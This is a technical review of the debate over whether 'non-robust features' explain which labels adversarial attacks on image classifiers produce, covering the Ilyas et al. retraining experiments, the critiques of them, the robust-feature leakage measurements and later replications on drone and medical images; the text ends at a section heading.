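# Testing whether non-robust features predict the labels chosen by adversarial attacks

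## Adversarial labels and non-robust features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs. A classifier that correctly labels a picture of a dog may label it "airplane" after a change to the pixel values too small for a person to see. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013 and have offered many explanations, including the high dimension of image data, overfitting to a finite training set, and the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances.

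Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that correlate with the class reliably enough to help a classifier label new pictures but are so faint that a small change can reverse them. On their account, an attack works by reversing these patterns. The altered dog picture now contains faint patterns that correlate with airplanes in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that relies on them labels it "airplane". If this is right, the wrong label is not arbitrary and should be recoverable from the non-robust features. Experiments can test this, though "recoverable" can mean several things.

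### Classifiers, representations and attacks

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, such as dogs, airplanes and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives a photograph of a dog as a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

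A neural network transforms this list layer by layer. Its internal activations for a picture are the representation of that picture, though researchers most often use the term for the activations of the layer just before the output. In a ResNet-50, a common image network, that layer has 2,048 units. In the last step, the network multiplies these 2,048 numbers by a set of weights for each class and adds up the results, and the class with the highest total becomes the label. A deep network is therefore a linear classifier applied to a learned representation, which is why Ilyas and colleagues treat the units of that layer as the features the network uses.

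An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 small changes that, added to the dog picture, make the classifier give a wrong label. If that label is "airplane", then "dog" is the source class and "airplane" is the adversarial label. The changes must stay within a size limit, ε, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately, so with ε = 8/255 no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole list. Ilyas and colleagues set an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is just over two brightness steps per value if the attack spreads the change evenly.

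Most experiments find δ by projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest available to anyone who relies on gradients alone. It has kept its place: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Its update rule under an ℓ∞ limit is

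x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(k), y) ) ]

Here x(k) is the picture after k steps, θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the label y. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each of the 3,072 values, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The rule keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by a small step α in that direction. It then applies the projection Π, which returns the picture to the nearest point inside the size limit. The attack can start from the original picture or a random point within the limit.

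In this form the attack is untargeted. It drives up the loss on the true label, "dog", and accepts whatever wrong label results. For a targeted attack, the attacker first fixes a label c, say "airplane", and goes down the loss for that label instead:

x(k+1) = Π [ x(k) − α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(k), c) ) ]

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 such targeted steps of length 0.1 for each CIFAR-10 picture. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the adversarial label, possibly at random, whereas in an untargeted attack the label depends on both the picture and the attacked model.

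One would expect the perturbation to contain some features of the target class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, notes that airplanes usually appear against a blue background, so the gradient towards "airplane" plausibly tints the dog picture slightly blue. He describes the gradient as the sum of a component that follows patterns in real images and a component that is random with respect to them. PGD moves along both, and how much each contributes is an empirical question.

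### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function f that takes an input and returns a number. They rescale each one so that over the data it has mean 0 and variance 1, and they state their definitions for two classes, with y = +1 for one and y = −1 for the other. Writing E for the average over the data distribution:

- A feature is **useful** if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. In words, it correlates with the true class.
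- A useful feature is **robust** if E[ inf over permitted δ of y · f(x+δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0. The "inf" is the lowest value that any permitted perturbation can produce, so the correlation has to survive the worst case.
- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if its ρ is clearly above zero while the worst-case average fails to reach even γ = 0.

The definition considers the worst case for each feature separately. A feature counts as non-robust if some small change could reverse it, whether or not PGD against a particular network did so. Ordinary training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, since any useful feature lowers the loss. Adversarial training penalises reliance on anything an attack can reverse, because it attacks the training pictures as it goes and trains the network to give the correct labels anyway. In this literature, a "robust model" is usually a network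 trained in that way.

As a toy example of these definitions, suppose half the pictures show dogs (y = +1) and half show airplanes (y = −1). Three numbers represent each picture, and an attack may change each number by up to ε = 0.1.

The first number, x₁, measures a coarse property such as body shape, and is +1 for every dog and −1 for every airplane. The feature f₁ = x₁ has an average y · f₁ of 1, which an attack can lower only to 0.9. The second, x₂, is a faint texture with values of +0.05 or −0.05, whose sign matches the class in 90% of pictures. Rescaled to unit variance, it gives f₂ = 20x₂, with an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A change of 0.1 in x₂ moves f₂ by 2, so the worst-case average is −1.2. The third, x₃, is equally faint, but its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the class. The feature f₃ = 20x₃ averages 0 on ordinary pictures and −2 in the worst case.

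| Feature | Average of y · f(x) | Worst case, ε = 0.1 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (shape) | 1.0 | 0.9 | useful, robust |
| f₂ (faint texture) | 0.8 | −1.2 | useful, non-robust |
| f₃ (faint noise) | 0 | −2.0 | useless |

The worst-case figures can fall below −1 because an attacked feature no longer has unit variance. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a shortcut for linear features like these: the worst-case average equals the ordinary average minus ε times a sensitivity term that depends only on the feature's weights and the spread of the data. For f₂ that term is 20, so the worst-case average is again 0.8 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.2. The texture is informative but fragile, because it varies by less than the attacker is allowed to change it. An attack moves a typical dog from x₂ = +0.05 to −0.05, which is the value for a typical airplane.

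When there are more than two classes, a reversed feature can point to any of several wrong classes, so it matters which one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, restate the definitions for many classes by letting a feature return one score per class and averaging the score for the true class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines features class by class, so that a useful feature for class c is non-robust if it correlates with some other class j after the perturbation. This definition is the closest to what a test of adversarial labels needs, because j is a candidate for the adversarial label.

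A useful feature predicts the class only on average. In one toy picture out of ten, f₂ points to the wrong class even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the same happens in real data. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 images, as one would expect if non-robust features generally help. On another 2,140 (4.28%), only the adversarially trained network was right. When they filtered out fine detail, where they expect non-robust features to lie, the ordinary network got 31.8% of those 2,140 images right. This suggests that non-robust features had misled it, but it had got all of these images wrong before filtering, so any alteration could only raise its score. The safer conclusion is that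 a feature can be useful across a dataset and still mislead on a given picture.

### The dispute over the definition

Two critics objected to the definition soon after it appeared, and neither objection is a quibble.

Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous. He argues that every distribution has non-robust features in this sense, so finding them in a dataset reveals nothing about its structure. Moreover, for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the toy case, let g equal x₁ when x₁ is exactly +1 or −1, and −x₁ everywhere else. On real pictures g and f₁ are identical, so g is as useful as a feature can be. But changing a dog's x₁ from 1 to 0.99 changes g from 1 to −0.99. By the definition, g is therefore a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragility comes entirely from how it behaves between the data points and not from anything about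 dogs or airplanes. Nakkiran's second complaint is that the definition depends heavily on the family of classifiers one has in mind, since a function like g matters only if those classifiers would ever compute it.

Nakkiran supports this with an example in which a network is vulnerable even though the data should contain no non-robust features, on any definition based only on the data. The images are all-black or all-white squares with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white even against changes of 0.9 per pixel value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these squares until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image, although the same network had still been robust after one pass through the data. He attributes the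 fragility to the network's fitting of the wrong labels.

Later work gives some empirical support to the complaint about families of classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) took non-robust features that worked well in supervised classification and tested them in methods that learn from images without labels (contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models). The non-robust features did poorly there, while robust ones carried over well. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Such features still count as useful under the definition, which requires only a correlation with the label, but this finding makes it harder to describe them as properties of the data alone.

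Goh objects that the definition of useful non-robust features also covers unintended cases. He first looked for such features among simple linear ones, using the principal directions of variation in CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. He found none, because the high-frequency directions were less robust but also less useful. However, he could construct them in two ways. One was to sum many weak, fragile directions into a useful feature, which he considers closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other was to mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

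In the toy case the mixture is m = (f₁ + f₃)/√2, where the division restores unit variance. The average of y · m is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the mixture is useful. In the worst case the average is (0.9 − 2)/√2, or about −0.78, so the mixture is non-robust. All its information about the class comes from the shape feature, which no permitted attack can reverse, and all its fragility comes from noise. If networks were vulnerable because of features like m, adversarial examples would be bugs, because the classifier would have mixed noise into a sound feature and an attacker would be exploiting that noise. Goh regards finding a definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem.

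Ilyas and colleagues cite Goh's comment in their paper and concede that their framework allows such mixtures. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team answers that their experiments nevertheless rule them out. In the relevant experiment, they attacked every training picture towards a label fixed by its source class, relabelled it with that adversarial label, trained a new network on the result and tested it on ordinary pictures. If the attack had worked through a mixture like m, it would have flipped only the useless, fragile part. The robust part would still have pointed to the source class, and the new network would have learned to tie it to the wrong label. It would then have failed on ordinary pictures, but the new networks did not.

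The argument is easy to check in numbers. Attack every toy dog towards "airplane" and every airplane towards "dog", moving all three values by the full 0.1, and swap the labels accordingly. Each of the three features now predicts the new labels perfectly (f₁ with its sign reversed), so a new classifier could learn any of them. On ordinary pictures the three choices come apart:

- A classifier that learned from f₁ ties dog shapes to "airplane" and is wrong every time.
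- One that learned from f₃ is guessing, and is right half the time.
- One that learned from f₂ is right 90% of the time.

Only the useful non-robust feature raises the new classifier's accuracy above chance. The same reasoning rules out Nakkiran's g in most cases, because a network trained on x₁ = 0.9 with the label "airplane" will learn the reversed shape rule.

The reply holds only if the new network can weigh the parts of a mixture separately. A network built to always combine f₁ and f₃ in one unit could learn m as a whole and still do fairly well on ordinary pictures. Nothing suggests that standard image networks are like this, but the possibility means that the experiments reduce the dependence on the family of classifiers without removing it. Engstrom and colleagues also allow that some features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

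The papers disagree less about the black and white squares than their titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues state in a footnote that their findings do not exclude other causes of vulnerability, and Engstrom and colleagues accept the squares as a real example of one. Crawford and colleagues have since given the two cases separate names. They use "data features" only for features statistically correlated with the data distribution, and call an attack that neither adds nor removes any of these an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one particular set of weights. They add that the two probably lie on a continuous spectrum. This narrower definition does not answer Nakkiran's objection, because g correlates with the data as well as f₁ does. In practice, researchers call a feature "useful and non-robust" based on experiments that test what networks can do with it.

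### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that non-robust features predict the adversarial label can mean three different things, and the experiments behind each look quite different.

When an attack succeeds, the adversarial label can always be recovered from the attacked model's own representation of the picture, because the output layer already computes "airplane" from a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in that representation. Testing whether the label can be recovered from features is therefore informative only if the test uses something the attack did not directly optimise, such as another network's representation or features that the experimenter chose beforehand on clean pictures.

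The forecasting task is to predict, from the clean picture alone, which wrong label an untargeted attack will reach. The task makes sense only for untargeted attacks. If the attacker draws the target at random, nothing in a dog picture can predict it. If the attacker always shifts "dog" to the next class on the list, anyone who knows the rule and the source class can predict the label without looking at any features. Even for untargeted attacks, accurate forecasts may require only the source class. If most attacked dog pictures end up classified as cats, a forecaster who knows only that the picture shows a dog will do well.

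The teaching test checks whether a new network trained on attacked pictures with their adversarial labels learns to classify ordinary pictures correctly. This is the experiment from the reply to Goh. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with targets fixed by the source class.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. After an attack that moves every value by 0.1, the sign of the noise feature f₃ predicts the adversarial label perfectly, but a network that learns from f₃ still performs at chance on ordinary pictures. Beyond this toy example, Nakkiran built real attacks that hit their targets almost every time, yet a new network learned nothing useful about the true classes from them.

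Perturbations can teach a network useful features even when the attack's target labels are impossible to predict. Random targets, for example, gave the higher of the two retraining scores. Labels can also be predictable when the perturbations contain no such features. Suppose a network's weights happen to place its "frog" region right beside its "dog" region. Anyone who has watched a few attacks on it will correctly predict "frog" for the next dog image, although the perturbation need not contain anything associated with frogs in real photographs.

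Teaching a new network with perturbations and reading the adversarial label from them are more closely related, because a perturbation that teaches a network must carry some information about the label. But an attempt to read the label can still fail. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on non-robust features, so a simple classifier trained on a robust model's representation might predict the adversarial label poorly, even for images from which an ordinary network learns well. That result would reflect the robust model's representation, and the images could still contain the features.

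## Training a new classifier on attacked images

Ilyas and colleagues relied mainly on retraining to make their case in 2019. If an attack only exploits quirks of one network, a new network trained on the attacked images should learn nothing that helps it classify real photographs.

### The 2019 experiment

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then turned the same images into a new training set and trained a second network on it. The procedure was as follows:

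1. Pick a target class for each image.
2. Run targeted PGD against the first network, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until it assigns the image to the target class.
3. Keep the attacked image, label it with the target class and drop the true label.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs, in the ordinary way.
5. Test the new network on the untouched CIFAR-10 test images, with their true labels.

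To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with nonsense labels. The experiment has two versions, which differ only in how the target is picked in step 1. In the random-target set, each image gets a label drawn uniformly from all ten classes, so about one image in ten keeps its true label. In the shifted-target set, each image gets the class that follows its true class in CIFAR-10's standard order, so every airplane becomes an "automobile", every dog a "frog" and every truck an "airplane".

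The team repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, for which they sorted ImageNet photographs of animals into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The ℓ2 limit for these images was 3. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues replicated the CIFAR-10 experiment. The table gives each new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10, 2019 | Restricted ImageNet, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2026 replication |
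|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Attacked images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, all four retraining scores are far above chance. The network trained on the shifted-target set of Restricted ImageNet also learned something, but its 64.4% is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures because the nine groups are very uneven. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories, so if the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score 58%. Training on the shifted-target set would not teach a network to do this. If the shift follows the order in which the paper lists the groups, all the dogs are labelled "cat", and a network that always gave the most common training label would answer "cat" and be right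 on only 2–3% of the test images.

The replication closely matches the original result on random targets but falls ten points short on shifted ones. One possible reason is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network does not depend on incidental details. Ilyas and colleagues used it for the random-target set on CIFAR-10 but not for the shifted-target set. Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe includes random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. These changes could blur faint patterns while leaving a dog's shape intact, and a network that relies on shape in the shifted-target set learns to mislabel dogs. Neither team tested this explanation. Both papers also report single figures with no spread over repeated runs, so some of the ten-point gap may be noise.

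The choice of training settings may also have biased the results. Researchers normally choose these settings using a validation set held back from the training data. Here the held-back images would carry the same nonsense labels as the rest, so good validation accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also searched over learning rates and other settings, and might have picked ones that happened to suit the CIFAR-10 test images. They therefore tested both networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set collected by other researchers. The random-target network scored 55%, lower than on the original test set, as is usual for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The shifted-target network scored 44%, which was no lower than its original score.

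### Robust feature leakage

The random-target set gives higher scores, but the shifted-target set is the stricter test. In the shifted-target set, every image of a given class gets the same wrong label, so a classifier that learns to recognize the visible object will mislabel normal test images. This doesn't happen with the random-target set, where the visible object is unrelated to the assigned label.

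In the shifted-target set, the object predicts the label perfectly, but a network that relies on it learns the wrong rule, as with the shape feature in the toy example. To do well, the network has to pick up the faint patterns from the attack, even though the object is much more visible and predicts the training labels just as reliably. Ilyas and colleagues state the condition that, in this set, useful non-robust features should correlate positively with the new label and robust features negatively.

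In the random-target set, the new label is drawn without regard to the object in the image, so its correlation with robust features should be about zero. It may not be exactly zero, because an attack changes every feature the network uses, including the robust ones. The attack cannot reverse robust features, but it can shift them slightly towards the target, and a new classifier may be able to learn from that shift.

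In an example from Engstrom and colleagues, a feature f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attack can change f by at most 0.1, so f is robust. The target labels are drawn at random, so f has no correlation with them before the attack. The attack then raises f by 0.1 in every picture with the target label "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in every picture with the target label "dog". Cats labelled "cat" end up at 1.1 and cats labelled "dog" at 0.9, while dogs labelled "cat" end up at −0.9 and dogs labelled "dog" at −1.1. The average of f is now 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog".

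Because of that difference, a simple learner will give f a small positive weight. Any positive weight is enough to classify every cat and dog correctly on clean pictures, where f is always 1 or −1. In this example, the new classifier's perfect accuracy would come entirely from a robust feature. With shifted targets, the learner would give f a negative weight and get every clean picture wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of this happens on CIFAR-10. He used the ten outputs of a linear classifier with certified robustness as features. Each output is a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate its robustness exactly instead of estimating it with an attack. Each feature stays useful for its class under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25, and the classifier's prediction stays the same under such changes for at least 80% of test images. He then trained a second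 linear classifier on the attacked images, using only these ten features as input.

The second classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted targets. Chance is 10%, so robust features do leak label information into the random-target set. In the shifted-target set, the classifier learns the wrong rule from robust features, as intended. Goh concludes that the random-target result should be interpreted cautiously and that the shifted-target result is better supported.

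Goh compares his 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the wrong figure. He worked with CIFAR-10, for which the paper by Ilyas and colleagues reports a random-target score of 63.3%. Its score of 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet. (An appendix also reports 87.68% for a CIFAR-10 set, but that set was built by another method.) His comparison figure for shifted targets, 44%, is the correct one for CIFAR-10. The correction makes the leak look larger. His classifier recovers 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter, whereas a total of 88% would imply about a sixth.

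Even the corrected fraction is only a rough guide to what the new deep network did. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since features from a robust deep network might give a higher one. But the figure could also be too high, because he certified his features against changes of 0.25, while the attack could make changes of 0.5. Some of the features he counted as robust might not meet the definition at 0.5. His classifier also had only robust features to use, whereas a deep network with access to stronger patterns may have relied on them much less.

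Ilyas and colleagues' own results point the same way. They rebuilt both training sets by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations seldom change such a network's prediction, so these images should contain few strong non-robust features of the target class. Like the linear classifier, a new network trained on them scored somewhat above chance with random targets (25.2%) and below chance with shifted ones (5.8%).

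In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that leakage occurs and say that it was one of their main reasons for making the shifted-target set. They also point to a comparison in Appendix D.6 of the original paper, which measures how far the shifted-target network relied on the visible object. The network was scored twice on the same clean test images, first against the true labels and then against labels moved one class along, so that "frog" counted as the correct answer for a dog. A network that had learned from visible objects would do well on the second scoring.

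| Network attacked to build the training images | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |

The lower row is a control. When the attack leaves few strong patterns in the images, the new network learns to label dogs as "frogs", so the training procedure does not prevent it from using the object. In the upper row, the network bases most of its predictions on the perturbations, even though the object is a clear and perfectly reliable cue.

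The network still learned some of the wrong rule from the object, however. In the upper row, it assigned 16.2% of the test images to the shifted class, compared with the 6.3% expected if its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Without this competition from the object, the perturbations could probably have taught the network to score higher than 43.7%. Part of the gap between 63.3% and 43.7% therefore comes from the object misleading the network in the shifted-target set, and part may come from leakage that helped in the random-target set, so the gap does not measure leakage alone.

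Engstrom and colleagues use the same numbers against Nakkiran, who had suggested that PGD might mostly exploit bugs and pick up some real features along the way. They argue that if the perturbations contained only a slight trace of real features, a new network would have learned mainly from the visible object. This is a good argument that the patterns are strong, but it does not establish that they caused the first network's error, because a perturbation may contain useful features and also exploit something else.

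### Learning from a model's mistakes

Leakage raises doubt about which features the new network learned. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) raised a more basic doubt about whether the perturbations matter at all.

He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, stopping at a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images with this network's predictions and removed the images it had classified correctly, which left 18,768 unattacked images with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18, trained on these images for 50 passes, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. This is higher than the 43.7% from shifted targets, though the comparison is loose because the architectures differ.

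Wallace describes this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network, and a new network can use them to partly reconstruct the trained one. On this view, the 2019 experiments are one case of learning from prediction errors, and the perturbations "are not necessary to enable learning".

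Wallace added two stranger examples. In the first, a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled the pictures of clothing in FashionMNIST, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels then recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits, or 94.5% if Wallace first matched the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to those of the digits. In the second example, he scattered 32 points in a square, gave each a random label and trained a small network until it classified all of them correctly. He then trained another network on adversarial versions of the points, using the wrong labels the first network gave them. This second network classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly.

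Engstrom and colleagues welcome the experiments and reply that distillation, properly understood, is their own hypothesis. They argue that the new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, because retraining also works when the two have different architectures. It must be copying features, and these can help it classify clean test images only if they predict the labels of those images.

They interpret the 18,768 mislabelled images the same way. A half-trained network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse in a field "frog". The new network learns the same association from that image, and it classifies real frogs correctly more often than chance.

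They add that labels matching a trained network's predictions are not enough for a new network to learn from a dataset. The attacks Nakkiran designed not to transfer also produce such labels, yet a new network learns nothing useful from them. This is the strongest part of the reply, because distillation in general cannot explain why a new network learns from one such dataset and not the other.

Engstrom and colleagues also reply that a deep network is far too flexible for its labels on a limited set of points to determine it, whereas d + 1 suitably labelled points can determine a linear classifier in d dimensions. This part of the reply is weaker, because Wallace claims only that the new network "somewhat" recovers the old one, and a network can reach 44% accuracy without being close to a full copy. They cite an earlier failure to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise,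 but random noise is a poor substitute for photographs.

The reply answers some of Wallace's claims more fully than others. His claim about the role of the perturbations is largely settled by a difference between the two experiments. In Wallace's set, the labels were a half-trained network's predictions for each image, so images and labels were already related. In the random-target set, the labels were drawn at random. Without the perturbations, they would be unrelated to the images, and a new network trained on them would perform at chance. Without the perturbations in the shifted-target set, a new network would learn to label dogs as frogs. Perturbations are therefore unnecessary for learning from wrong labels in general, but a network could not learn the true classes from the random-target or shifted-target set without them.

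The example with 32 points is also compatible with the 2019 result. Its labels were random, so there was no real pattern to learn, and Wallace tested the new network on the same points that the first network had memorised. Adversarial examples can evidently transfer a memorised boundary to a new network. On CIFAR-10, however, the new network was tested on photographs that neither network had trained on, so memorised training labels would have been of little use.

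The clothing example is harder to dismiss. A picture of a dress contains no "8", but it scores high on whatever combination of strokes and edges the digit network uses to detect an "8", and training on such pictures was enough for another network to recognise real eights. In the same way, a network could learn about airplanes from an attacked dog picture because the picture scores high on the functions that the first network uses for airplanes, even if it contains nothing found in a photograph of an airplane. Those functions are still useful features under the 2019 definition, so the example does not contradict the claim as Ilyas and colleagues worded it. The stronger claim that the dog picture now contains a faint airplane texture needs different evidence.

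### Other ways of learning

The retraining result may hold only for networks trained with labels, since Li and colleagues found that non-robust features do poorly in methods that learn without labels.

Li and colleagues built their data with another method from the 2019 paper rather than using the relabelled attack images. The method changes one picture slightly until the network's representation of it resembles that of a second, unrelated picture, then gives it the second picture's label. The result still looks like the first picture. Supervised training on such a set gave the 87.68% mentioned above, so an ordinary network also learns well from these images. They made a robust counterpart of the set by applying the same method to an adversarially trained network.

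Each method first trained a network on one of these sets. A linear classifier was then trained to predict the labels from the network's representation and scored on ordinary test images. The supervised network served as the baseline. Because some methods do better than others on ordinary images, the table shows each score divided by the same method's score when trained on the original images.

| Learning method | Robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, CIFAR-10 | Non-robust features, Tiny-ImageNet |
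|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion model | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.134 |

Scores drop steeply for non-robust features, but one could object that the comparison is unfair. Masked image modelling trains a network to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. Both tasks depend mostly on what is plainly visible, and in the non-robust set the visible object is unrelated to the label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn faint patterns. The low scores might therefore reflect which features these methods learn, and the patterns could still be informative.

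In an appendix to the paper, the team ran the reverse test, using non-robust features from networks trained without labels, and the results weaken this objection. On images built with a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 41.80%, while supervised training reached 22.18%. For features from a diffusion model, the figures were 39.41% and 12.47%. Methods that don't use labels can therefore learn from non-robust features if the features come from the same kind of network, and supervised networks have difficulty using those features even with labels.

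Still, the methods may differ less than their relative scores imply. Elsewhere in the paper, a contrastive network classifies 78.51% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that is also the baseline in the table, a relative score of 0.433 is an accuracy of about 34%, which is well above chance and not far below the 41.80% that contrastive learning reached on patterns from contrastive networks. Non-robust features then look partly shared between methods and partly specific to them. A positive result in the retraining test is therefore evidence about networks trained with labels, which are also the ones that the attacks in question target.

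### Other kinds of data

The 2019 experiments used photographs of everyday objects and animals. Two later studies applied the recipe elsewhere and came to opposite conclusions.

Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained small networks to separate drones from everything else. This kind of task is called one-class because the "everything else" seen in use may look quite different from the training examples. The team gave each image a random label, "drone" or "not drone", attacked it towards that label, and trained a new model on the attacked images with their new labels. They did this with three networks and tested each new model on both attacked and clean test images. They measured average precision, which combines how many of the drones a model finds with how often it is right when it labels an image "drone".

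On attacked test images, MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 had nearly perfect scores, while EfficientNetB0 scored 0.496 under an attack limit of 0.25, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the strongest attack, all three networks were near chance on clean test images. Lau and colleagues conclude from the results on attacked images that non-robust features were useful in MobileNetV3 and ResNet18 and useless in EfficientNetB0.

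That conclusion is too favorable to the first two networks, because the definition used here requires a useful feature to predict the class in ordinary images. A model that classifies attacked images almost perfectly but does no better than chance on clean ones has probably learned some trace of the attack, like the noise feature f₃ in the toy example. All three networks failed the clean-image test.

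The failure is weaker evidence against the original theory than the title implies, because the set-up differs from the 2019 one in several ways. The strongest attack could change each colour value by 0.5, which is half the brightness range and about 32 times the common limit of 4/255. Changes of that size can affect robust features too, and may produce images so unlike photographs that little of what a classifier learns from them carries over to clean images. With weaker attacks, scores on clean images generally rose but remained far below those of models trained on the original data. The training set was also small, with 328 drone images and 328 others. The experiment trained only the final part of each classifier, on top of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, so it was a narrower test than training a whole network from scratch.

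*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, from April 2026, follows the original set-up much more closely. It covers five tasks from MedMNIST, a group of small medical image datasets that includes tissue slides, CT scans, chest X-rays and ultrasound. For each task, the team trained a Wide ResNet (a wider version of the ResNets above) on images of 32 by 32 pixels and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They attacked each of these towards a randomly chosen class, using 100 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, then trained a new network of the same type on the relabelled images. They avoided pretrained weights because these would bring in features from other data.

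The new networks scored well above chance on all five tasks. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides, they scored 59.24%, compared with about 11% for guessing, 88.55% for a normally trained network and 76.08% for an adversarially trained one. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, they scored 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. All these figures average the accuracy over classes, so favouring the most common class does not raise the score. Doubling the attack limit to 8/255 raised scores slightly on some tasks and lowered them by more on others, but every score stayed well above chance.

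The same networks did much worse on test images corrupted with noise, blur or changes in contrast. Accuracy fell to only slightly above chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST, where performance held up. The features were therefore useful for new images from the same source, as the definition requires, but mostly not for corrupted ones.

The study's main weakness is that it has no shifted-target set and does not measure leakage. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, robust features alone raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 10% to 23.5%, and they could have made a similar contribution here. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of the 59.24% on PathMNIST, but the study does not show how much it explains.

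PneumoniaMNIST has only two classes, so if the random target always differs from the true class, every healthy image is labeled "pneumonia" and every pneumonia image "healthy". The training set is then effectively a shifted-target set, in which the visible signs of disease predict the wrong label, and 81.62% is a stronger result than any on CIFAR-10. If the target can also be the true class, about half the images keep their correct label and leakage remains possible. The paper describes the target class as selected at random, which fits either reading.

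## Reading the adversarial label from a network's representation

The retraining experiments give only indirect evidence about the attacked model, because they measure the accuracy of a second network. A more direct test is to examine the activations that an attacked image produces and find which ones predict the adversarial label.

When an attack makes a network classify a dog picture as an "airplane", the full representation always predicts the new label, because the output layer computes the label from it. The test is informative only if the experimenter divides the units into a robust and a non-robust part and compares how well each part predicts the new label. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the non-robust part should predict "airplane" while the robust part should still mostly predict "dog". The result depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the units.

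### Ways to split a representation

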